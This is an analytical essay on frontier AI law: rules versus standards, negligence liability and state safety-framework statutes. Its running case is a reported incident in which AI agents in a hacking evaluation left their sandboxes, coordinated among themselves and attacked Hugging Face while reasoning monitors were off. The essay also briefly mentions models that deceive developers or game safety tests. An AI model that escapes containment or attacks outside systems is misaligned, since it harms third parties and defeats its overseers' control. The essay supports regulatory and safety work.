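# How regulators can settle frontier AI safety duties before enforcement begins

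## What has to be settled, and what the law requires until it is

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are called frontier developers, and statutes usually identify them by training compute, revenue or spending. Much of this law states the developer's duty in open terms, such as reasonable care or adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk (the risk of mass death or injury, or of very large damage). Lawyers call such a duty a standard, as distinct from a rule, which specifies the required conduct in advance. Under a standard, a developer may learn what the duty required only when an authority fines it or a court orders it to pay for harm. A regulator can spare developers that wait by specifying some of what the duty requires beforehand.

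One duty that still lacked such content in the summer of 2026 was to isolate AI agents while testing how well they can hack. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction. It was not settled how well a developer must isolate them during these tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they did both through an internal server that let them install software packages.

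Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) can support either side of an argument about fault. The company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and the agents escaped by chaining together previously unknown software flaws. But OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, did not run on these evaluations, and an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May. OpenAI's technical report adds that a security alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' improvised message board, and that on-call staff advised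 that there was no need to stop the run. It describes the controls as having "balanced security and utility based on OpenAI’s understanding of the threat at the time".

The independent inquiry does not determine whether the isolation was good enough, because its agreed scope left out the effectiveness of safeguards, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought that OpenAI's own report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. A court may never rule on the isolation either, because Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

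After the event, OpenAI wrote internal rules that require reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at or above a stated capability level use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What a regulator has to decide

Someone has to decide whom the duty covers. The model behind most of the July activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a duty that began at release would have missed it. Training compute, another common trigger, can also miss capable models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, at a cost of at least $100 million.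 In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller version of its o1 model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. The bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

Even counting the operations is contentious, because it is unclear whether a developer should include the compute it spent on generating synthetic training data or on a failed run that it restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer the law to cover companies, for example based on their annual spending on AI research and development. The law would then cover a company's unreleased prototypes, whatever their size, along with everything else it does.

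The regulator must also decide what a covered developer has to do. For isolation the options run from very general to very specific:

- an outcome, such as no agent reaching any outside system;
- a process, such as attacking the sandbox before each series of evaluations and recording the result;
- particular measures, such as separate credentials for each agent, no shared package server, or live monitoring with a named person who can stop the run.

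A duty to achieve an outcome lets the developer choose the engineering, but the developer cannot be sure it has complied until the evaluation has ended safely. Requiring a list of measures provides that assurance at once, though the list may not cover the next unknown flaw.

Regulators also have to settle what evidence they will accept. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and was satisfied with it. A regulator could accept a developer's own test, require the logs, or send in an outside tester. The choice depends partly on whether the evidence has to prove compliance or adequacy. Compliance means that a developer followed its frontier AI framework, the written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Adequacy means that the framework was good enough. Perfect records showing that a developer followed a weak isolation policy would prove compliance but not adequacy.

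Finally, the law has to settle who makes the final decision on whether a developer has met its safety duties: the developer itself, the regulator, a government-licensed private body, or a court. If the law leaves this open, a developer can satisfy its regulator and still lose before a jury two years later on the same facts.

### Negligence, the law that applies meanwhile

Where a regulator has not answered these questions, general law applies. Criminal law fits the July incident badly. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that the main US computer-crime statute requires intent, and that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. It suggests that negligence may fit better. Negligence is part of tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers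 negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law gives compensation.

**Duty.** A company must take reasonable care to avoid injuring anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, or damaging their property, even if it has no contract with them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), published two years before the incident, gives a hypothetical example in which a developer's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the containment and damages property on millions of machines. According to the paper, the developer would plausibly be liable. Hugging Face's position is less clear because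 negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A court would have to decide whether stolen credentials and the cost of cleaning servers count as property damage or only as financial loss.

**Breach.** A jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant acted as a reasonably prudent person would have. A legislature or agency can settle part of that question in advance by setting a specific requirement, such as a speed limit. A violation may then count as proof of unreasonable conduct without further argument. Lawyers call this doctrine negligence per se, and Lawfare describes it in an article on AI liability.

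Industry custom matters too. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is weaker evidence against negligence. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though the trade did not generally carry them.

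Industry custom on isolation might well help OpenAI. Minnesota Lawyer reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models breached other companies' systems, and a jury could conclude that OpenAI's sandbox was about as good as anyone's. A claimant would answer with *T.J. Hooper*, which held that following industry custom does not rule out negligence. OpenAI already had monitors and was using them on many training runs, so the precaution was available.

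**Causation.** The claimant must connect the missing precaution to the injury. OpenAI has helped claimants do this by stating that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A defendant could reply that the August system reflects lessons learned from the incident and proves little about the monitoring available in early July.

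### Why this tells a developer little in advance

Suppose an engineer at another company has to design a sandbox next month. Under negligence law, the engineer has to work out what a prudent developer would do, with very few decided cases as a guide. The blog Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that lawyers have long struggled to say what the standard of care is for software developers. The law firm Hogan Lovells says reasonable care is harder to judge in AI cases because no single authoritative federal standard exists.

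Precedent will accumulate slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that years, even decades, can pass between filing a claim and final judgment, and that most viable claims settle first. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case about harm to a teenager, a Florida federal court refused in 2025 to dismiss the suit at the outset. The companies then agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so no jury decided what reasonable care required. Each US state also has its own tort law, so the answer in one state may not hold in another.

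In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that current law makes developers liable only if they omitted a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the harm. He gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. The court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

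In the isolation case, a court working in this way would look at patches, credentials and logs. It would probably not ask whether a company should run a persistent model with hacking skills and reduced safeguards on a network connected, even indirectly, to the outside world, though a regulator might regard that as the main decision.

Weil's claim is somewhat too strong as a statement of law, since *T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find an omission negligent even when the whole industry shares it. The claim is more persuasive as a prediction, because the claimant has to name the missing precaution and prove that it would have worked, and most of the people who could testify about new precautions work for the developers.

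Weil doubts that regulators can write rules that ensure safety, and prefers to make developers, who know more, bear the cost of their own judgment. He proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was, as the owner of a pet tiger does. He would add punitive damages for near misses that reveal a risk of something much worse. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, took a similar position within weeks of the breach.

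That is a serious objection to settling duties beforehand, but his alternative has limits that he partly concedes. Punitive damages can make a company account for a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than any insurable loss only if about 1,000 near misses occur for each catastrophe. If only ten occur, the incentive is far too small. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts hesitate to extend strict liability to new activities, and that a company can't pay more than it has. The engineer designing a sandbox would also know who pays for an escape but not how much isolation to build.

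### Ramakrishnan's case for improving negligence

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence has gaps and wants the courts to fill them. He argues that negligence covers more than product liability, the special law on defective products. Product liability may not cover AI models at all, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. Even if it did, it would not cover many harms that arise without a commercial sale, such as harm from a model that a company uses only internally. Negligence covers those cases, including the July incident. He also thinks negligence is better suited than strict liability to a technology with large benefits for people other than the developer and its customers, since strict liability may lead developers to withhold useful capabilities.

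Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. One would widen the duty of care by having courts require developers to take care not to release agents whose acts would be intentional torts or crimes if a person committed them. At present, if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim, because the loss is only financial.

The other change would let a claimant whose case involves a clear model malfunction go to the jury on that fact alone, without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. A more aggressive version would then require the developer to prove that it had taken care. Courts could define a malfunction by comparison with human crimes, by society's clear expectations of safety, or by the developer's own intentions for the model. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a malfunction under any of these definitions.

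Both changes would help claimants more than they would help the engineer. A malfunction doctrine identifies behaviour that a model must not show, but it does not establish how much testing, isolation and monitoring a jury will accept as reasonable care if the model shows that behaviour anyway.

Ramakrishnan does not claim otherwise, and he gives a stronger reason for regulation in advance. Liability can discourage a developer from investigating its own risks, because any findings it records may become evidence against it. Any claimant's lawyer would quote OpenAI's admission that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The METR investigators, Wijk and colleagues, faced a related pressure. They acknowledge that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outside researchers in future affected judgment calls in drafting, although they stand by their conclusions.

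Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. He wants public bodies or credibly neutral experts to oversee how developers investigate and reduce risk, with tort law as a backstop in case the industry captures the regulator or the regulator lacks the necessary skill. How much a regulator should settle, given the harm that both uncertainty and premature rules can do, is a separate question.

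### Three dates

"Before enforcement" is ambiguous, because up to three dates matter for any statutory duty:

- the duty date, from which developers must comply;
- the enforcement date, from which an authority can issue orders or fines for breach;
- the claims date, from which private parties can sue.

In the European Union, for example, the duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before they could be enforced. A statute may also give private parties no right to sue under it. They can still sue for negligence, because negligence law already applies without a statute.

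Suppose a legislature requires "adequate isolation" during cyber evaluations from 1 January 2027, but its regulator can't impose fines until 1 January 2028. The law has no provision on private suits. In March 2027, a developer's agents escape from a badly built sandbox and wreck a hospital's computers.

The developer has broken the law, but the regulator cannot yet fine it. The wording of the statute determines whether the regulator can fine it in 2028 for conduct in 2027, and a court might still set the fine aside if the developer had no fair notice of what "adequate" meant. The hospital can sue for negligence immediately and can also rely on the breach of the statute, which courts often treat as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence when the statute was meant to prevent that sort of harm. Guidance that the regulator publishes in December 2027 would be in time for the first fines,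 but eleven months late for developers who had to comply from January and nine months late for the hospital's case.

### The instruments

When a regulator settles a duty for its own purposes, it does not automatically settle it for claimants. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that, unless the legislature has specified otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. They advise legislatures to be careful before giving developers more protection than that. The usual starting positions are below, and a statute can change any of them.

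| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | Does it protect against private claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rule: required conduct, fixed beforehand | The regulator, within powers from the legislature | All developers in scope, and the regulator until it amends the rule | Not fully. Compliance helps the defence; breach is strong evidence of negligence |
| Guidance: the regulator's published reading of a duty | The regulator | No developer | No, though a court may consider it when judging reasonable care |
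| Code of practice: measures that developers may adopt to show that they meet a duty | Its drafters, usually with official approval | Developers that adopt it, to the extent the law provides | No. If most of the industry follows it, departing from it may be evidence of negligence |
| Safe harbour: protection from a penalty or claim on stated conditions | The legislature sets the conditions; a regulator or court decides whether the developer met them | The authorities or claimants whose powers or claims it limits | Only if its text covers private claims. It may bar them, or create a rebuttable presumption of care that a claimant can overturn with evidence |
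| Private verification: assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence or designation | The verification organisation, under government supervision | Developers that join the scheme, or all in scope if the law makes it compulsory | Only if a statute attaches protection. Otherwise the assessment is evidence |
| Prospective ruling: an answer on one developer's facts before it acts | The regulator | Usually the regulator, towards that developer and on the facts disclosed | Not normally, since the injured person took no part in the ruling |
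| Release review: examination of a model before the public can use it | The regulator or a public testing body | The developer of that model, if the law makes release depend on the result | No. Passing is evidence of care at release, and says little about earlier internal testing |

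## Deciding how much to settle in advance

A legislature that wants developers to isolate their agents can list the required measures in the statute, or it can require "adequate isolation" and leave the detail to a regulator or the court that hears the first case. Lawyers and economists debated this choice long before frontier AI, mostly for accidents and pollution, and much of what they worked out applies here.

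### Paying for harm or preventing it

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of making a risky activity safer. The state can make the people responsible pay for harm afterwards, or it can tell them beforehand what precautions to take. He found that the better choice depends on four things:

- whether the public authority or the private party knows more about the risk;
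- whether the private party could pay for all the harm it might do;
- how likely it is that a victim would sue;
- how much each system costs to run.

Companies tend to understand their own activities better than officials do, which usually favours liability over regulation. Liability also usually costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid whether or not one happens. Regulation can be the better choice when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or is unlikely to be sued, because it then has little reason to fear a judgment.

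With frontier AI, regulators have strong reasons both to leave duties open and to settle them in advance. Developers know far more about their models than any authority does. But a catastrophe could cost more than even a very large company owns, and many victims would never sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company developed it. The cost of administering the rules matters less than usual, because only a few companies are in scope.

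Shavell thought that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment called for direct constraints. Frontier AI could cause harm on a similar scale, but the authority would have to write the constraints while knowing less than the companies it regulates.

### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, considered a state that has already chosen to impose a duty and must decide whether to work out what the duty requires beforehand, in a rule, or afterwards, under a standard. Rules cost more to make because officials have to investigate the subject in advance. Standards cost more to use because each company has to predict what a court would decide, and the court then has to work out the answer from the facts.

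Rules are therefore worth the work of drafting where the same situation keeps coming up. Kaplow adds that companies are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Large developers run agent evaluations all the time, and the isolation question comes up in every series. The first release of a model with some new dangerous ability is much rarer, and no two such releases are much alike, so a detailed rule would take a lot of work to draft and apply to very few cases.

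Kaplow also separated the timing of a law from its level of detail. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have missed o1-mini because its drafters relied on compute and training cost. They could have written a more detailed test in advance that took account of what a model can do. A judge who applies an open standard afterwards can be just as crude, for example by looking only at whether the developer had a written policy. When people complain that a rule catches too much or too little, the problem is often that the rule lacks detail, which a regulator can add if it knows enough.

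### A worked example

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, examined how a company behaves when it is unsure what standard of care a court will apply. The company has a reason to take more care than it should, because extra care makes a finding of liability less likely. It also has a reason to take less, because it might escape liability for carelessness, and either incentive can be the stronger one.

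The following figures are imaginary and in millions of dollars. A developer can spend 10, 20 or 30 on isolating its agents. Expected harm to other people, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is then 60, 40 or 35. Adding the two gives a total cost to society of 70, 60 or 65, so 20 is the best level of care. Raising spending from 10 to 20 prevents 20 of harm, but spending another 10 prevents only 5 more.

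Under a clear standard of 20, a developer that spends less than 20 pays for all the harm, and one that spends 20 or more pays for none. The developer's total cost is lowest, at 20, when it spends exactly 20.

Now suppose the law requires only "reasonable isolation". The developer estimates that the probability of a court finding it liable is 0.9 if it spends 10, 0.5 if it spends 20 and 0.1 if it spends 30. Its total expected costs are then 64, 40 and 33.5 respectively, so it spends 30. The last 10 prevents only 5 of harm, but it reduces the developer's expected liability payments from 20 to 3.5.

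That calculation assumes that claimants and authorities pursue every breach. If they pursue only one in five, the developer's expected costs under the unclear standard fall to 20.8, 24 and 30.7, so it spends 10, whereas it still spends 20 under the clear standard.

| Care | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost: clear standard | Developer's cost: unclear standard | Clear, one breach in five pursued | Unclear, one breach in five pursued |
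|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 64 | 22 | **20.8** |
| 20 | 40 | **60** | **20** | 40 | **20** | 24 |
| 30 | 35 | 65 | 30 | **33.5** | 30 | 30.7 |

The lowest figure in each cost column is in bold.

The clear standard produces the right level of care over a much wider range of enforcement. With these figures, it does so whenever the chance of pursuit is above about 17%, while the unclear standard does so only when the chance is between about 29% and 61%. Under the unclear standard, the developer spends too little when the chance is below that range and too much when it is above.

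Higher damages correct for the unclear standard only if courts choose a suitable multiple. If courts multiply damages by five, to make up for the four breaches in five that nobody pursues, the developer's expected costs return to 64, 40 and 33.5, and it overspends again. Doubling the damages would work, because the costs would then be 31.6, 28 and 31.4. But a court would need figures like those in the table to know which multiple to choose.

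A single vague duty could produce both errors at the same developer. If escaped agents wreck a hospital's computers, the hospital will probably sue, so the developer has reason to take great care to prevent such accidents, or at least to take care that looks good in court. Harm spread thinly over people who cannot trace its source is closer to the one-in-five case.

### What the example takes for granted

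Above all, the example assumes the regulator knows that 20 is right. If it sets the standard at 30 by mistake and someone pursues every breach, the developer spends 30 and society bears a cost of 65, the same result as under the unclear standard. If it sets the standard at 10, the developer spends 10 and the cost to society is 70.

Combining an overly strict rule with weak enforcement is worse than either mistake alone. Suppose the standard requires a developer to spend 30 on care, but the regulator pursues only one breach in five. Counting the risk of being pursued, the developer's expected total cost is 30 if it complies, 28 if it spends 20 on care, and 22 if it spends 10, so it spends 10. A regulator that rarely detects breaches may get more care by requiring 20 than by requiring 30.

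The example also assumes that the developer can estimate its chances in court, cares only about average cost and could pay for any harm. It uses the same figures for every developer, although a company with weaker models might need to spend only 10. It also assumes that a court can see how much care the developer took. In reality, spending is an imperfect measure of isolation, because a company can spend 30 on the wrong equipment.

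Finally, the analysis assumes that nothing changes over time. Suppose an engineer invents a sandbox that costs 10 but protects as well as one that costs 30. If a rule required particular equipment, a developer would gain nothing by adopting the new sandbox until the regulator amended the rule.

### The case for waiting

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains why a regulator might get the number wrong. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and hold information that outsiders lack. For example, to find out what a model can do, testers have to draw out its full ability with prompts, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. The best techniques can differ greatly between models, and a company's own staff know which ones work on theirs.

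Specific rules can also become outdated as methods change. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers had relied heavily on this method to make models refuse harmful requests. By 2024, some research suggested that they might get better results by intervening directly in a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour. A statute requiring the older method would have obliged developers to keep using it even if it no longer helped.

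The US nuclear industry shows that regulators can require the wrong practice even when they know a lot. They began with specific requirements for power plants, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident and which many people thought too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. AI regulators lack an advantage that nuclear regulators had at first. As Schuett and colleagues point out, nuclear regulators had more relevant expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology.

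Companies can also game a precise rule. Volkswagen built diesel cars that met emissions limits in the test and exceeded them on the road. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on a published safety test without making it safer in use.

These are good reasons not to write detailed rules on subjects that nobody understands yet. They are weaker reasons to do nothing, because industry practices become fixed even without a regulator. If every large developer runs its evaluations through a shared package server, that becomes the industry custom, and developers can cite it in court.

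### Leaving the duty to the courts

Some advocates of liability would go further and make it the main instrument. Weil and Arnold (2025) give three reasons in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft report about frontier models. Liability is proportional, because a developer that expects to cause more harm expects to pay more. It is flexible, because the developer chooses its own precautions. It is also "fact-bound", because a court decides after the harm, when everyone knows more.

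Another argument for liability over regulation is that people who disagree about the risk can still support it. Regulation makes companies pay for precautions at once, so legislators have to agree that the risk is large. Liability costs a developer much less if the disputed harm never happens.

The worked example supports part of this. Under strict liability, if every case is pursued and every judgment is paid, the developer bears the whole cost to society, which is 70, 60 or 65 depending on the option it chooses. It chooses 20, where that cost is lowest, and no official has to know that 20 is right. A regulator with perfect information could not do better.

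This result holds only if the developer can pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the developer could pay at most $250 billion. It would then count only a quarter of the expected harm. Its total costs under strict liability would be 25, 30 and 38.75, so it would choose the lowest and spend 10 on care. Under a clear standard of 20, it would still spend 20, because the extra 10 of care would save it 15 in expected damages.

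Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is particularly strong for extreme risks. Best practices there are undeveloped, which makes prescriptive rules difficult, and the event that triggers a claim is clear and rare, which reduces the danger of excessive litigation. Both points are fair, but compensation also works worst for extreme risks. Damages cannot compensate people who have died, and a court that waits for the full facts of a catastrophe acts too late to prevent it. A regulator can act on a near miss in which nobody suffered enough damage to sue.

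Another obstacle is that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, as Van der Merwe and colleagues note. Some harms, such as election interference, also do not easily count as an injury or property damage that a claimant can sue over.

Liability also relies on each company's own estimate of its risk. The companies most eager to release models may be those that, however irrationally, think their models are the safest, and the threat of damages deters them least. A legal minimum applies whatever a company believes about its models.

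Weil and Arnold expect that investigators will generally be able to trace harm to a particular AI system. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident, especially where several companies have modified or deployed the model. Traceability probably varies with the harm. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI had kept the logs, and a criminal who uses a model has no reason to preserve such evidence.

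Courts have two advantages over a regulator. They can adapt to new facts case by case, without formal rule-making, and companies would find it harder to capture many courts in many states than one agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep liability for these reasons, but they would probably choose regulation for frontier AI if they could have only one.

### Broad principles first, specific rules later

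Schuett and colleagues propose a way to regulate early without writing detailed rules at the start. They place every requirement on a spectrum from high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that prescribe particular conduct. Policymakers choose a point on that spectrum separately for each requirement and for each level of authority: legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. Requirements at lower levels are normally more specific.

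For frontier AI they recommend three measures at the outset:

1. The law obliges developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules only where people already know what to require.
2. Regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles.
3. Governments urgently build up the regulators' expertise.

The requirements become more specific as good practice emerges and the regulators learn.

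Oversight separates this approach from self-regulation. Schuett and colleagues would give regulators access to information and the power to correct bad practice. Before deploying a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. They also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

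An official stationed at OpenAI before the July incident might have learned of the warning signs that an internal team saw in late May. If that official had the power to stop the evaluations, they would not have needed a prior rule about package servers to do so.

Like the case for waiting, the proposal assumes that risks are changing and poorly understood, safety practices are young, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators have limited expertise. It also depends on some more doubtful claims.

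Regulators may be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible for a sandbox, since an expert can often find a flaw in one without being able to design an ideal one. It is less plausible where nobody has a reliable test of success.

Another argument is that frontier developers are rich enough to handle legal uncertainty. They can afford the lawyers, but the worked example shows that a company that can survive the uncertainty may still spend too much or too little. Schuett and colleagues themselves list over- and under-compliance among the weaknesses of principles.

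They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but admit it is unclear whether this favors rules or principles. Companies that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit the gaps in a rule.

The staged approach also has a weakness. Developers who know that their current practices will later become the rule have a reason to keep those practices cheap. The regulator can see what developers do but cannot easily see what better precautions would have cost. It therefore needs evidence from outside the industry, or at least from the most careful developer as well as the typical one.

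Somebody must also decide when a practice is mature enough to become a rule. If nobody has that job, the first stage may continue by default. The legislature can give the job to the regulator and set dates for it.

### A test for sorting duties

A regulator can combine these arguments into four questions about each duty:

1. Do experts agree on conduct that would serve the duty's purpose?
2. Can someone other than the developers specify that conduct, and revise it as quickly as methods change?
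3. Would a mistaken rule do less damage than having no rule?
4. If the duty fails, could a court put things right afterwards?

If the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, the regulator should write the rule now. If not, it can still require an aim, a date and a written record, and leave the method to the developer. The answer to the question about courts determines how closely the regulator should supervise in the meantime. Lighter supervision may be enough if money could repair the harm, but otherwise officials need access from the start, even if they cannot yet write a rule.

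Most duties have some parts that pass the test and some that fail.

| Duty | Do experts agree on good conduct? | Who could specify it? | What to settle now | What to leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Largely | The regulator | Which events count, the deadline, the recipient and the contents | When to publish a flaw that nobody can yet fix |
| Security of model weights | Partly | The regulator, with national security specialists | Access limits, logs and regular attempts by hired attackers to break in | Defences against attacks that are peculiar to AI |
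| Capability testing | On the subjects more than the methods | Regulators for the subjects, developers for the methods | What to test, when, with which outsiders and in what isolation | How to elicit a model's full ability |
| Alignment | Very little | Nobody yet | A written account of methods and evidence, and access for outside researchers | The methods themselves |

Incident reporting is the easiest duty to settle in advance. Schuett and colleagues would make reporting duties quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they want and routinely collect it from companies. Developers also have reasons to report too little, such as protecting their intellectual property. A rule might require a report within a fixed number of hours whenever an AI agent reaches a system outside its test environment. Defining reportable incidents too broadly would waste staff time on unnecessary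 forms, but without a rule the regulator may never learn of the event. The reports would also give the regulator information it needs to settle other duties.

Publication needs more caution because a public report could help attackers exploit a flaw. Unlike with ordinary software, developers often do not know how to repair a flaw in a model.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can remove the developer's protections and use the model at a fraction of what it cost to train. Nobody can recall the copy, so a court could do little afterwards. Schuett and colleagues put security in the middle of the spectrum. Ordinary cybersecurity has established standards, and national security specialists know things about state attackers that many developers do not, so the usual assumption that the company knows best is partly wrong here. But good security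 depends on the details of each system, and researchers are still working out which attacks on AI systems are feasible. The regulator can therefore set a baseline now and leave requirements for the newest defences undecided.

Schuett and colleagues would keep the requirement for capability testing fairly abstract, including in voluntary standards. A slightly more specific version could name the types of capability to test, involve independent testers and have developers take the results into account when deciding on deployment. A fixed protocol for eliciting a model's capabilities would soon be out of date, and a developer that followed it might underestimate what its model can do.

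The July incident began in a test of hacking ability, so a duty to run such tests creates its own danger. A regulator can specify separate credentials and live monitoring for these tests sooner than it can specify the tests themselves, because both are ordinary security measures.

Regulators can settle far less in advance about alignment, the work of making a model pursue the goals its developer intends, than about incident reporting. Schuett and colleagues found some agreement on promising lines of research but little on their relative importance or how best to pursue them. If regulators required a particular method, they would probably choose the wrong one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that government institutes could outline research areas, and perhaps the share of resources that developers should spend on them, while researchers choose their methods.

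A regulator could also require each developer to record how it checks whether a model behaves as intended, what evidence would change its conclusion, and who can stop the work if that evidence appears. The regulator would then have to send in people able to assess these records, because neither a checklist nor a later lawsuit could replace their judgment.

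## Setting minimum requirements for the safety frameworks developers write

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks describing how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer can face penalties for not following its own framework. A state can enforce these promises without knowing what good practice is, but the developer decides how much to promise.

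### The state laws

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things:

- the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous;
- how it reduces the risk when a model reaches a threshold;
- how it uses outside assessors;
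- how it protects model weights;
- how it responds to serious incidents;
- how it manages risk from models that it uses internally.

The company must then follow its framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for each violation. No state agency can specify what a framework must contain under each heading. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the Act's definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

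*United States*, a survey of the new requirements by the lawyer Tam, reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The act uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. Where the office has not finished rules by 1 January, when the duties begin, developers will have to work from the statute alone until it does.

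Illinois adds an outside check. Tam reports that developers there will need an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The main House bill on frontier AI already lists very similar subjects for frameworks to cover.

### What following a framework proves

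Suppose two companies run the same cyber evaluation through the same kind of shared package server, and in both cases agents escape. In its framework, Company A promised separate credentials for each agent and a live monitor who could stop the run, but it provided neither. Company B promised "isolation appropriate to the risk" in its framework.

Company A and Company B used equally bad sandboxes. Company A broke its framework, so the state can fine it, but Company B can reply that it kept its promise to assess the risk and choose a sandbox to match.

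A law of this kind therefore requires developers to follow their frameworks without defining what makes a framework adequate. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because the company could be found in violation of any precise promise it makes.

Under SB 53, a developer that regrets a precise promise can withdraw it without anyone's approval, though it must publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), identifies this freedom to revise commitments at will as the main source of instability in self-regulation.

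Compliance audits do not solve the problem, because an auditor could honestly report that Company B had complied in full.

Publication is still useful because it lets researchers and rival companies compare frameworks, and lets a claimant in a negligence case show the jury a public promise that the developer broke. Developers with the most precise frameworks also run the greatest risk of having their promises used against them in court.

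### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. Fortune reported days later that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group argued that the framework called for safeguards at that level against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety work. It said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

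OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that had High cyber capability and could also act autonomously over long periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but these were proxy tests, which OpenAI supplemented with its own experts' judgement. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

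California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed.

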